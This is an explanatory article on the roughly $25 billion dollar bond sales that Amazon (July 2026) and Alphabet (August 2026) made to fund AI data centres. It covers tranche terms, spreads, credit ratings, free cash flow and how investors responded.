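# Alphabet's and Amazon's $25 billion bond offerings for AI infrastructure in 2026

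## How large bond sales work and why Amazon and Alphabet are borrowing

In the summer of 2026, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each borrowed about $25 billion by selling bonds in US dollars, largely to help pay for the data centres, servers and chips that artificial intelligence runs on. News of Amazon's sale, of at least $25 billion, came on 7 July, and Alphabet sold its bonds on 6 August. Both companies are hyperscalers, firms that run very large cloud data centres. The term usually also covers Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

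On 6 October 2026, The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* put the technology sector's borrowing since January at around $500 billion, and other headlines that month gave similar totals. The two $25 billion sales were by then two and three months old.

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The buyer pays now, collects interest until a set date and then gets the face value back. The interest, called the coupon, is a fixed or floating percentage of the face value. Buyers of these bonds are lending to Amazon or Alphabet as a whole, so Amazon's retail business and Alphabet's search advertising back the debt as much as AI does. The buyers own no part of either company and have no claim on any particular data centre.

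### From prospectus to first trade

Large US companies can complete a bond sale in a day because they do most of the legal work in advance. They keep a general registration on file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and add a preliminary prospectus on the morning of the sale. The prospectus describes how the bonds will work, where they rank if the company fails and how the company plans to use the money. The planned use is usually vague. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for a bond sale in May listed it as general corporate purposes. The cash goes into the same accounts as the company's other money, so when a newspaper writes that a bond pays for data centres, it is describing where the company's extra spending goes.

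A group of investment banks, called underwriters, runs the sale. They buy the whole issue from the company and resell it to investors for a small fee. They collect investors' orders before committing to buy, so they are seldom left with many unsold bonds.

The banks divide the issue into tranches, each with its own maturity and interest rate, because buyers want to lend for different lengths of time. A fund that manages companies' spare cash wants its money back in two or three years, while a life insurer that owes pensions in the 2050s wants a bond that runs until then. *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026) lists ten tranches in the August sale, and *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists eight in Amazon's.

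The banks announce price guidance for each tranche, their first suggestion of what the bond should pay. They quote it as a spread, the extra yield over a US government bond (a Treasury) of similar maturity. Yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the price paid, and it differs from the coupon whenever the price differs from the face value. Someone who pays $990 for a bond with one year left, a face value of $1,000 and a 5% coupon gets $1,050 back, so the yield is about 6.1%. Small differences in yield matter on multibillion-dollar offerings, and the market measures them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

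Quoting a spread separates the Treasury yield from the extra yield investors demand for lending to Alphabet instead of the US government. Alphabet can't control Treasury yields, which move throughout the day on news about inflation or government borrowing. A company's borrowing costs can therefore rise even when investors think no worse of it.

Orders come in over the next few hours. Their total is called the order book, and as it grows, the banks cut the spread. The spread on Alphabet's longest bond, which matures in 40 years, started at 155 basis points and ended at 130, according to Dina. That reduction will save Alphabet $2.5 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed, or $100 million over the 40 years.

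Some investors drop out when the spread falls, so the peak order book, which is the figure that tends to appear in headlines, is often larger than the final one. Stanciuc writes that orders for Amazon's July bonds peaked at around $62 billion and finished at roughly $41 billion. The peak can also overstate demand because investors who expect to receive only part of what they order have an incentive to order more than they want.

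Once the spread is final, the banks take the yield of the matching Treasury at an agreed moment and add the spread. For example, if the Treasury yields 5% and the spread is 130 basis points, the buyer's yield is 6.3%. The coupon is set at or slightly below that yield, so the bond sells at or just under its face value. The company and the underwriters sign the agreement, and the banks allocate the bonds to investors.

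Dealers usually begin trading a new bond as soon as investors know how much they are getting, some days before settlement, when the buyers pay and receive their bonds. Those first trades show whether the banks priced the bond well. If the spread narrows at once, the company could probably have borrowed more cheaply. If it widens, the buyers already have a loss, which they will remember at the next sale.

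That memory helps set the new-issue concession, the extra yield a borrower pays on a new bond compared with its bonds already trading. If a company's existing ten-year bonds trade at 90 basis points over Treasuries and its new ones are priced at 100, the concession is 10 basis points. It compensates investors for taking on much more of a single company's debt in one afternoon. Dina reports that Alphabet had to offer a concession in August despite the size of its order book.

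On $25 billion of bonds, one basis point costs $2.5 million a year, so a concession of 10 basis points costs $25 million a year, or $375 million if the bonds run for fifteen years on average. That is small compared with Alphabet's capital spending, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports capital spending of $51.4 billion for the third quarter, which is about $23 million an hour. A concession of this size is unlikely to decide whether a data centre gets built, and is more useful as a gauge of how full investors' portfolios are.

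### What the credit ratings mean

The spread investors ask for depends a good deal on the borrower's credit rating, which is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay in full and on time. S&P, one of the main agencies, rates borrowers from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to BB and below. The equivalent ratings at Moody's, its chief rival, are Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and Ba. For finer steps, S&P adds plus and minus signs and Moody's adds the numbers 1 to 3.

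Ratings of BBB- or Baa3 and above are investment grade. This is the most important cutoff on the scale because many insurers, pension funds and bond funds have rules that limit what they may hold below it. A company rated below it would struggle to find $25 billion of orders in a day at similar spreads.

Amazon and Alphabet are both rated well above the investment-grade cutoff. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Alphabet AA+, one step below the top rating, and Amazon AA, two steps below. Moody's rated Alphabet Aa2, also two steps below the top, and Amazon A1, four steps below. Amazon would have to fall six steps from its Moody's rating to lose investment grade.

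Investors in Alphabet's longest bonds can lose money even if the company makes every payment, because the price of an existing bond falls when yields rise. A high credit rating is little guide to this risk, which is greater for longer bonds. If yields rose by one percentage point, a 40-year bond with a 6.3% coupon, bought at face value, would lose about 13% of its price, while a two-year bond with the same coupon would lose less than 2%.

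### Profits up, cash down

Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon made $20.7 billion, so neither company is borrowing to cover losses. But profit is a poor guide to cash when a company is building this fast, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used, while the company pays the supplier up front. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment against its third-quarter profit. It spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the same three months, about six times as much.

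Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, catches the difference. Here is Alphabet's year so far, in billions of dollars, from the figures that Rijo and EconoTimes report (the first two quarters' operating cash, and the first quarter's free cash flow, follow by arithmetic):

| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
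| April–June | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July–September | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Nine months | 127.1 | 132.0 | −4.8 |

Dina notes that the second quarter's negative figure was Alphabet's first since it went public in 2004. The figure was released in July, shortly before the bond sale.

Capital spending is the main reason for the borrowing, but not the only one. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter from a year earlier, yet its cash from operations fell 13%. Rijo traces this mainly to working capital, the money tied up in items such as unpaid bills and inventory, which absorbed $17.4 billion. Inventory alone rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet's results do not explain the build-up, but Google has begun selling its own AI chips as complete systems, which it would have to store before delivery.

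Alphabet's largest quarter of capital spending in 2026 is still to come. On 28 October it reaffirmed its forecast of $195–205 billion for the year, which it had raised in July from $180–190 billion. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of that goes on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63–73 billion for the last three months. If operations bring in $42 billion in cash, as they did in the third quarter, capital spending will exceed that cash by about $21–31 billion.

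Amazon's shortfall is already much larger. The company reports its cash flow over rolling twelve-month periods, with capital spending net of proceeds from property sales and incentives. The first and last rows below come from Amazon's third-quarter release (2026), the second from its 2025 results, and the third from its first-quarter release (2026). Figures are in billions of dollars, and the spending column is the difference between the other two.

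| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

The March row shows the latest figures investors had when Amazon sought to borrow from them in July. Amazon's operations had produced a record amount of cash over the year to March, but that cash barely covered its spending. Between September 2025 and September 2026, its cash from operations grew by $37.6 billion, while its net capital spending grew by $94.8 billion. Alphabet still had $19.7 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September 2026, thanks to a strong final quarter of 2025.

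Amazon also raised its spending plans after selling the bonds. At the time of the sale, it still expected to spend $200 billion in 2026, as it had in February, up from $128 billion in 2025. Later in July its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the figure to $220 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that he kept to that figure in October. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, puts capital spending for the third quarter at $75.9 billion, one and a half times Alphabet's.

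### Why borrow with money in the bank

Shortfalls like Amazon's make borrowing look unavoidable, but Alphabet has raised far more than it was short of. Its free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was negative $4.8 billion. In the same months, EconoTimes reports, it issued $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion of notes in other currencies. It also sold new shares. Free cash flow excludes some large uses of cash, such as dividends, acquisitions and debt repayment, but the size of the difference suggests that Alphabet is mostly raising money for future expenses.

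Gerut reports that Alphabet is expected to spend $300 billion on capital projects in 2027, although the company has put off giving details until its fourth-quarter results. Its operations generated about $180 billion in cash in the twelve months to September. If that grows by another 13%, the rate for the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet would still need nearly $100 billion from other sources to cover a $300 billion budget that year.

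Much of this spending is also no longer optional. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's full quarterly filing with the regulator that the company has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for items such as chips, servers and electricity. Alphabet also has $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not started yet, and $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which cost it nothing unless those companies fail to pay. The payments are spread over many years, and customers have signed contracts that should bring in revenue to offset them. But a company with about a trillion dollars of commitments needs a cash reserve, and it would be unwise to spend all of it just because it could.

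A cushion also helps a company cover surprises. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software, Rijo also reports. Its working capital swung by $21.2 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, not far short of the whole August bond sale. A company that waits until it needs the money has to take whatever terms the market offers that week. Investors sold technology bonds heavily in July, partly because of Alphabet's own bigger spending plan. By early August they were buying again, and Alphabet went ahead with its sale.

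A company that borrows while keeping its cash reserves pays less than it seems to, because the reserves earn interest. If it borrows $25 billion at 100 basis points over Treasuries and keeps an equal sum in Treasuries of the same maturity, the two Treasury yields cancel out and its net cost is the spread, or $250 million a year. In effect, it pays that amount to have cash on hand in case it needs it. Borrowing also reduces taxes, since US companies can generally deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits. At the 21% federal rate, a 6% bond costs a profitable company about 4.7% after tax.

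Another common argument is that long-lived assets should be financed with long-term debt, so that the people who use a building in 2050 are still paying for it. This seems right for the building and its power supply. It is much less convincing for servers, which take 60% of Alphabet's budget and which technology companies usually write off over five or six years. A company that sells a 40-year bond in 2026 will still be paying interest on it after scrapping six or more generations of chips, and will have to repay it from whatever business it has by then.

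Whether the borrowing is wise depends on what the data centres earn, and management and shareholders have recently disagreed about that. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon can afford the programme and will spend significantly more in 2027, 鲍 reports. He expects sales at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years. Amazon's shares still fell 7% in after-hours trading. Alphabet's had dropped more than 11% the evening before, though slower growth in search advertising was a major reason. The independent analyst Luke Lango, whom Gerut quotes, called Alphabet's trouble a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand.

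Bondholders have less reason than shareholders to worry about how well AI investments perform. They receive the same interest whether the returns are excellent or only adequate, so they mostly care whether the rest of the company can cover the payments. At an illustrative 6% rate, a $25 billion issue would cost $1.5 billion a year in interest. Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter alone was $40.6 billion, about 27 times that amount.

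## Amazon's $25 billion dollar bond sale in July 2026

On Tuesday 7 July 2026, Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds through Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. It was the company's second large dollar bond sale in four months, and investor demand was weaker than for the first. Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) lists the eight tranches. The last column below is the spread multiplied by the amount borrowed.

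| Maturity | Interest | Amount ($ billion) | Spread (basis points) | Cost of the spread ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Floating | 0.75 | 58 over SOFR | 4.4 |
| 3 years | Fixed | 3.5 | 40 over Treasuries | 14.0 |
| 5 years | Fixed | 4.25 | 55 over Treasuries | 23.4 |
| 7 years | Fixed | 3.0 | 70 over Treasuries | 21.0 |
| 10 years | Fixed | 4.5 | 80 over Treasuries | 36.0 |
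| 20 years | Fixed | 2.75 | 100 over Treasuries | 27.5 |
| 30 years | Fixed | 4.0 | 110 over Treasuries | 44.0 |
| 40 years | Fixed | 2.25 | 125 over Treasuries | 28.1 |

The coupon on the floating-rate notes moves with SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans backed by Treasuries. Their spread of 58 basis points isn't directly comparable to the 40 on the fixed three-year notes, because the two spreads are measured from different benchmarks.

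Amazon pays $194 million a year more on the seven fixed-rate tranches than the US government would pay on the same sums, an average spread of 80 basis points. It could have roughly halved that extra interest by borrowing everything for three years, but it would then have had to repay or refinance all $25 billion in 2029, regardless of market conditions. The bonds instead run for 14.6 years on average, and $9 billion of them run for 20 years or more.

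Amazon said it would use the money for general corporate purposes, which may include capital spending, acquisitions and repaying debt, according to The Edge Singapore.

### What "senior unsecured" gives a lender

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* describes the bonds as senior unsecured notes. "Unsecured" means that Amazon has pledged no particular asset that holders could seize if it defaulted. They would have to sue or, in a bankruptcy, claim a share of whatever the company was worth.

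"Senior" describes where the bondholders would rank for repayment if Amazon went bankrupt. Lenders with collateral would take that collateral first. Senior unsecured creditors would then divide what was left in proportion to what Amazon owed them, and shareholders would get nothing until all creditors had recovered their money. If $60 billion remained to cover $100 billion of senior unsecured claims, each of those creditors would get 60 cents on the dollar.

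Amazon makes $20 billion a quarter and is very unlikely to go bankrupt. The equal ranking matters more because Amazon might borrow again. Bonds of this kind generally don't limit further borrowing, and new senior notes rank equally with old ones. Someone who lent to Amazon for 40 years in July therefore has no priority over those who lend to it later, however much they lend.

Morgan Stanley estimates that the hyperscalers' leverage doubled from 0.9 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8 by July 2026, 董 reports in *AI“无底洞”！亚马逊再发债250亿美元，AI概念债券遭全线抛售*. Leverage is usually measured as debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The hyperscalers' level is still modest for investment-grade companies, but it is now higher than the energy industry's.

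### Smaller than the March sale, and harder to sell

Amazon's July sale was smaller than its March sale, when it sold $37 billion of dollar bonds after first aiming for $25–30 billion. Stanciuc is therefore wrong to call the July sale Amazon's biggest of the year. Treasury & Risk's *Amazon issuing nearly $50 billion in bonds* (2026) ranks the March dollar sale as the fourth-largest US corporate bond sale on record, and the largest that didn't fund an acquisition. Amazon also sold €14.5 billion of bonds in March, then borrowed in Swiss francs in May and Canadian dollars in June.

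Stanciuc's figure for Amazon's total borrowing since the start of 2025, just over $70 billion, also looks too low. Fortune's *Amazon's $25 billion surprise bond sale dangled extra yield* (2026) counts $92 billion in 2026 alone, including the July bonds. A $15 billion sale in November 2025 brings the total to $107 billion. 董 reports $82 billion before the July sale, and adding that sale's $25 billion gives the same total.

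The November sale was Amazon's first in dollars for three years, and Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years* gives its terms. Here are the three dollar sales side by side:

| Sale | Amount ($ billion) | Reported orders ($ billion) | Orders divided by amount | Spread on the longest bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15 | about 80 | 5.3 | 85 basis points (40 years) |
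| March 2026 | 37 | about 126 | 3.4 | 130 basis points (50 years) |
| July 2026 | 25 | about 62 | 2.5 | 125 basis points (40 years) |

Orders shrank relative to the amount on offer with each successive Amazon sale. Size may explain some of the first drop, since attracting orders for five times $15 billion is easier than for five times $37 billion. It can't explain the second, because the July sale was a third smaller than March's and drew only half the orders. US investment-grade sales in 2026 had drawn orders averaging about four times their size, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*. Bank of America judged Amazon's July sale the weakest new issue from any hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025, according to a note quoted by Fortune.

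The spread over Treasuries on Amazon's 40-year bonds also widened, by 40 basis points between the sale eight months earlier and the one in July. That adds $9 million a year in interest on the $2.25 billion Amazon borrowed at that maturity in July. The March spread is harder to compare because that bond's term is ten years longer.

All these order counts were taken at or near the peak, before investors knew the final terms. In July the banks opened with a spread of about 145 basis points on the 40-year notes and finished at 125, and they cut the spreads on the other tranches too. As spreads fell, investors withdrew a third of the orders, leaving orders for 1.6 times the bonds on offer. If investors had on average asked for 1.6 times what they wanted, true demand would only just have matched supply.

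### How much extra Amazon paid

Andrzej Skiba, who runs US fixed income at RBC Global Asset Management's BlueBay, expected a new-issue concession of 10 to 15 basis points, according to 金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026). Bank of America put it at 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds.

The concession on Amazon's new 20-year notes is hard to measure, partly because the sale itself moved the prices of the company's existing bonds. One of those bonds also matures in 2046. 金融界 reports that the older bond's spread widened by about 21 basis points on the day of the sale, to 97. The new notes were priced at a spread of 100, so the concession was 3 basis points compared with the older bond's spread after it widened, or about 24 compared with its spread before.

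The larger number seems closer to what the sale cost Amazon, since the old bond fell largely because investors were selling it to make room for the new ones. But it is probably an extreme case, as 中财网's *亚马逊250亿巨债发行 科技债券遭大规模抛售* (2026) reported that spreads on Amazon's existing bonds widened by only 7 to 10 basis points.

The 21-basis-point widening in the 2046 bond's spread also cost its existing holders about 2.5% of its price in a day, assuming Treasury yields did not change. Many of the funds the banks were calling on 7 July presumably still held bonds from Amazon's March and November sales, so they had often just lost money on Amazon.

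### Three sales in a few weeks

They had also lost money on bonds from two other companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, sold $25 billion of bonds in June. SpaceX, which makes rockets and builds AI data centres, followed with its first bond sale on 23 June. With Amazon's, the three sales came to about $75 billion, according to *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*, 许's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

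Spreads on hyperscaler bonds had widened because investors expected heavy borrowing in 2026, and 许 reports that the first few months of sales went fairly smoothly. The companies then borrowed more than investors had planned for. Nvidia and SpaceX both got reasonable terms, but their bonds fell soon after trading began, which disappointed funds used to a quick gain on new issues.

SpaceX's bonds did worst. The company had no older bonds to guide pricing, and investors disagreed about what the new ones were worth. By mid-July the spread on its ten-year bond had widened by almost half a percentage point, which would cost a buyer nearly 4% of the price if Treasury yields stayed the same. Investors with that loss would want a wider spread on the next offering, which was Amazon's.

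Bank of America called Amazon's sale a surprise. Companies often avoid borrowing between the end of a quarter and the publication of their results, and Amazon did not publish its second-quarter results until later in July. Buyers on 7 July could not have known that Amazon would add $20 billion to its spending plan later that month.

The timing of the sale makes sense given that Amazon's operations were barely generating enough cash to cover its construction spending, which was still rising. Amazon probably also had reason to sell before other companies that might borrow from the same funds, while those funds still had room for more bonds.

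Investors made some of that room by selling bonds they already held. John Lloyd, who oversees credit investments across several markets at Janus Henderson, compared it to selling one house to buy another, 金融界 reports. But he added that bonds of this kind were already plentiful and that most portfolios held a lot of them. The selling therefore extended to other companies' bonds. Over the week of the sale, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds widened by 0.12 percentage points and on Meta's by 0.16, while investment-grade spreads widened by 0.02 on average.

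The difference is good evidence that AI borrowing was the cause, because worry about inflation or a recession would have affected other companies' bonds too. The average includes the hyperscalers, so everyone else's spreads must have moved by less than 0.02.

### Why fund managers hold back

None of the investors in these reports thought Amazon had become a risky borrower. Lloyd said the big technology companies' finances remained sound, but he and Skiba both held fewer of their bonds than the market index does. Both expected the companies to keep spending more than forecast and to borrow to do it. 许 reports that Travis King, who runs investment-grade corporate bonds at Voya Investment Management, said everyone knew more bonds were coming, so nobody wanted to buy all they could.

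Rough arithmetic shows why that is sensible. Suppose a fund can buy Amazon's ten-year notes at 80 basis points over Treasuries, or hold Treasuries for two months in case something cheaper comes along. Waiting costs it two months of the extra yield, about 0.13% of the money. If the spread widens by 15 basis points in that time, the fund avoids a loss of about 1.1%. Assuming the spread otherwise stays the same, the fund should wait if it thinks the chance of that widening is more than about 12%. After Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon, investors would likely have put the chance higher than that.

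If enough managers reason this way, spreads widen immediately. These managers won't pay yesterday's price for a bond they expect to be cheaper in September, so a company borrowing now pays more because investors expect other companies to borrow later.

Many pension funds and insurers are also limited to putting 2–3% of their assets into any one company, Karen Choi, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, said in August, according to ifeng's *科技巨头们发债如喝水，债市说喝不动了* (2026). With a 2% limit, a $10 billion portfolio that already holds $180 million of Amazon's bonds can buy only another $20 million. It might buy that $20 million if the spread were wider, but it couldn't buy more at any spread. The banks then have to find investors with more room under their limits, or ones who didn't much want the bonds at the old price.

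Fund managers who avoid the hyperscalers' bonds also take a risk. Clients judge most bond funds against an index that gives more weight to companies with more debt. As the hyperscalers borrow, their share of the index grows, and so does the risk of avoiding them. If the borrowing slows and their bonds recover, managers who don't own them fall behind. Ryan Jungk, who helps run investment-grade corporate bonds at Newfleet Asset Management, said that getting technology bonds wrong largely determines a fund's performance for the year, 许 reports.

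Nobody knows how much borrowing is still to come. Lloyd noted that the highest forecasts for AI investment over the next several years exceed $10 trillion and that the range of outcomes remains wide. 董 reports that Goldman Sachs, one of the four banks selling Amazon's bonds, had advised clients the weekend before to hedge against a bubble in hyperscaler debt.

Skiba thought spreads would stay under pressure unless the companies sold a lot more shares to help pay for their spending. However, Alphabet had announced a share sale of more than $80 billion in June, and bond investors mostly took it as a sign that the company would spend even more.

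### Why Amazon paid it

Companies usually try to keep bond investors happy because they will need to borrow from them again. Jungk complained that the hyperscalers no longer try. He said bond managers talked about nothing but these sales, while the companies saw them as a routine way to raise money.

The sums suggest that he is right. An extra 20 basis points is near the top of Bank of America's range for the longest bonds alone. If Amazon paid that much extra on all $25 billion, it would cost $50 million a year, or about $730 million over the average life of the bonds. That is less than 0.4% of what Amazon planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

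Running short of computing capacity could easily cost Amazon more. The company says demand for AI computing is growing faster than it can add capacity, according to ServerNews' *Amazon выпустила облигации на $25 млрд, чтобы покрыть затраты на ИИ-инфраструктуру* (2026), and sales at its cloud division had risen 28% in the latest quarter. If $25 billion of data centres earned 10% a year, opening them four months late would cost Amazon about $830 million. The 10% is only an illustration, and Amazon could probably have waited a few weeks for a calmer market without delaying any building. But August might not have been calmer, and Amazon would have gained little even if it had been.

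Amazon tried to reassure investors, whose main worry was the next sale, by telling the underwriters that it didn't plan to borrow again in 2026. The promise wasn't binding. 金融界's *亚马逊年发债超千亿，250亿新债需求腰斩，全球AI债券规模达3350亿美元* (2026) reports that the sale had met Amazon's dollar funding needs for 2026 and that the company would issue no new debt that year, but adds that later borrowing would depend on market opportunities. In September, Amazon sold its first sterling bonds.

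## Alphabet's $25 billion dollar bond sale in August 2026

Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds on Thursday 6 August 2026, a month after Amazon's sale. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, 4.6 times the amount on offer, and Dina reports that only Oracle and Amazon had drawn more earlier in the year. Alphabet still agreed to pay considerably more interest than it had on similar bonds in February.

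Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $25 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026), a notice from Alphabet's lawyers, lists the ten tranches. The February coupons in the last column come from the firm's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering*.

| Due | Interest | Amount ($ billion) | August coupon (%) | February coupon, same year due (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Floating | 0.75 | 4.078 at first | none sold |
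| 2028 | Fixed | 1.25 | 4.500 | none sold |
| 2029 | Floating | 0.5 | 4.238 at first | none sold |
| 2029 | Fixed | 2.0 | 4.625 | 3.700 |
| 2031 | Fixed | 3.5 | 4.875 | 4.100 |
| 2033 | Fixed | 2.5 | 5.200 | 4.400 |
| 2036 | Fixed | 4.5 | 5.450 | 4.800 |
| 2046 | Fixed | 3.0 | 6.250 | 5.500 |
| 2056 | Fixed | 4.5 | 6.375 | 5.650 |
| 2066 | Fixed | 2.5 | 6.500 | 5.750 |

*Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026) is the source for the starting rates on the floating-rate notes. It reports a total sale of $24.15 billion, but the tranches it lists add up to $25 billion.

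The bonds run for 15.5 years on average, about a year longer than Amazon's July bonds, according to SEC API's *Alphabet Inc.* (2026), an analysis of the company's regulatory filings. They add roughly $1.4 billion a year to Alphabet's interest bill, which was $1.3 billion in the second quarter alone, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. On the $2.5 billion due in 2066, Alphabet will pay $162.5 million a year in interest, or $6.5 billion in total by maturity.

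Some reports describe a smaller sale because they came out before it was finished. Mullick's *Alphabet seeks up to $25 billion in latest AI-driven bond sale* (2026) gave a range of $20–25 billion on the day of the sale, and Outlook Business' *Alphabet is seeking to raise up to $25 billion* reported that the company hadn't settled the final size. A range lets a borrower take the lower amount if demand is weak, without seeming to have failed. Channel Insider's *Alphabet Prices $25B Bond Sale as AI Infrastructure Spending Climbs* (2026) confirms that the final size was $25 billion, the top of the range.

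Alphabet received $115 billion of orders, so it could probably have sold more bonds than the top of its target range, as Amazon did in March. It may have chosen not to because investors were already worried about how many bonds technology companies were going to issue.

### Why it cost more than in February

Alphabet issued $45 billion of dollar notes in the first nine months of 2026, all of it in the February and August sales. The two sales make a good comparison because seven of the August tranches mature in the same years as tranches from February.

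Alphabet's coupons at those seven maturities were all higher than in February, by 0.65 to 0.925 percentage points. The average increase, weighted by the amounts sold in August, was 0.75 points. Alphabet will pay about $169 million more a year in interest on those $22.5 billion of bonds than it would have at February's rates.

The 40-year bond, the longest in the August sale, yielded 75 basis points more than the 40-year bond Alphabet sold in February. A wider spread over Treasuries accounted for 35 of those basis points, and higher Treasury yields accounted for the other 40 or so. The spread was about 95 basis points in February, according to Particle.news' *Alphabet Raises Nearly $32 Billion in Global Bonds, Including a 100-Year Note*. In August it was 130.

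The 35-basis-point increase since February can be split further, with some guesswork. Yicai's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026), a Chinese report published before the size of the sale was set, says the new bonds offered spreads up to 40 basis points wider than Alphabet's existing ones. The banks first offered the 40-year bond at a spread of 155 basis points. If the 40 points applied to that bond, comparable Alphabet bonds were trading at around 115. In that case, the spread had already widened by 20 basis points since February, and Alphabet paid a final new-issue concession of about 15 on top. That concession costs Alphabet less than $4 million a year on the 2066 bonds.

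If the 2066 bond that Alphabet sold in February yielded 6.5% in August, the same as the new bond, it was worth about 89 cents on the dollar. Over those six months, its buyers would have lost nearly 11% of the purchase price and earned less than 3% in interest.

Alphabet's bigger spending plan had helped set off July's selling of technology bonds. Dina reports that a Meta data-centre deal got a lukewarm response around the same time. Like Amazon in July, Alphabet was therefore borrowing from investors whose technology bonds had recently fallen in value. The rise in Alphabet's coupons is about what one would expect under those conditions, but it would have been hard to predict from the size of the order book.

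### Two sales a year

Alphabet also had its banks tell investors that it plans to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. Yicai and Outlook Business interpret this as an attempt to ease worries about a constant supply of debt from technology companies.

The plan has some value to a buyer because it makes waiting for the next sale more expensive. For example, a fund considering the 40-year bond at 130 basis points over Treasuries might fear that another Alphabet sale will widen the spread by 15 basis points, which would lower the bond's price by about 2.1%. If the next sale might come in a month, the fund can hold Treasuries until then and give up only about 0.11% in extra yield. Waiting then makes sense if the fund thinks the chance of the wider spread is above roughly 5%. If the next sale is six months away, waiting costs 0.65%, and the chance has to be above about 30%.

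So a believable schedule should bring in some buyers who would otherwise hold off. It also helps funds near their limit on lending to one company, since they can let older bonds mature to make room for the next sale. The US Treasury sells its own debt on a published calendar for similar reasons.

The schedule gives Alphabet less freedom to choose when to sell bonds. If the market is poor when the next sale is due, the company has to pay more to borrow or depart from the schedule. But it can wait longer than most companies because it had $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, before the August sale, according to SEC API.

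A February and August schedule would not be much of a change, however. Alphabet had already sold dollar bonds in February 2026, before the August sale, and it sold $17.5 billion of bonds in November 2025. All three sales came within about two weeks of its quarterly results. The schedule would continue that timing, so buyers would always have recent accounts to look at.

The plan also doesn't limit the amount. Alphabet's last three dollar sales were $17.5 billion, $20 billion and $25 billion, and the next could be $40 billion. Alphabet may need nearly $100 billion from outside in 2027, and two sales of $25 billion would provide only about half of that. Investors who took "twice a year" to mean about $50 billion a year could be disappointed.

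The $25 billion figure also excludes bonds Alphabet sold in other currencies. Three weeks after the dollar sale, Alphabet completed its first bond sale in Australian dollars, worth A$5.5 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Inaugural A$5.5 Billion AUD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026). On 2 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026) relayed news of a bond sale in euros. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, $3.7 billion more than the August dollar sale.

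Alphabet's bonds in other currencies also affect holders of its dollar bonds. Senior bonds rank equally whatever their currency, so new ones dilute the claims of existing holders, and an investor with a worldwide limit on Alphabet's debt has to count all of them. However, Australian pension funds and European insurers supply much of the money for the non-dollar bonds, so Alphabet isn't competing for the same dollars when it sells them.

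The promise is also informal. Alphabet made it through its banks, not in the terms of the bonds, so bondholders have no remedy if the company returns to the bond market after three months. Its main reason to keep the promise is that it expects to borrow from the same investors for years.

### Why Alphabet drew more orders than Amazon

Alphabet's peak order book was nearly twice Amazon's, although the two companies borrowed the same amount. The table below uses the ratings at the end of 2025.

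| | Amazon, 7 July | Alphabet, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Peak orders ($ billion) | about 62 | about 115 |
| Peak orders divided by amount | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Opening spread, 40-year bond (basis points) | about 145 | 155 |
| Final spread, 40-year bond (basis points) | 125 | 130 |
| S&P rating | AA | AA+ |
| Moody's rating | A1 | Aa2 |
| Latest results | April | two weeks old |

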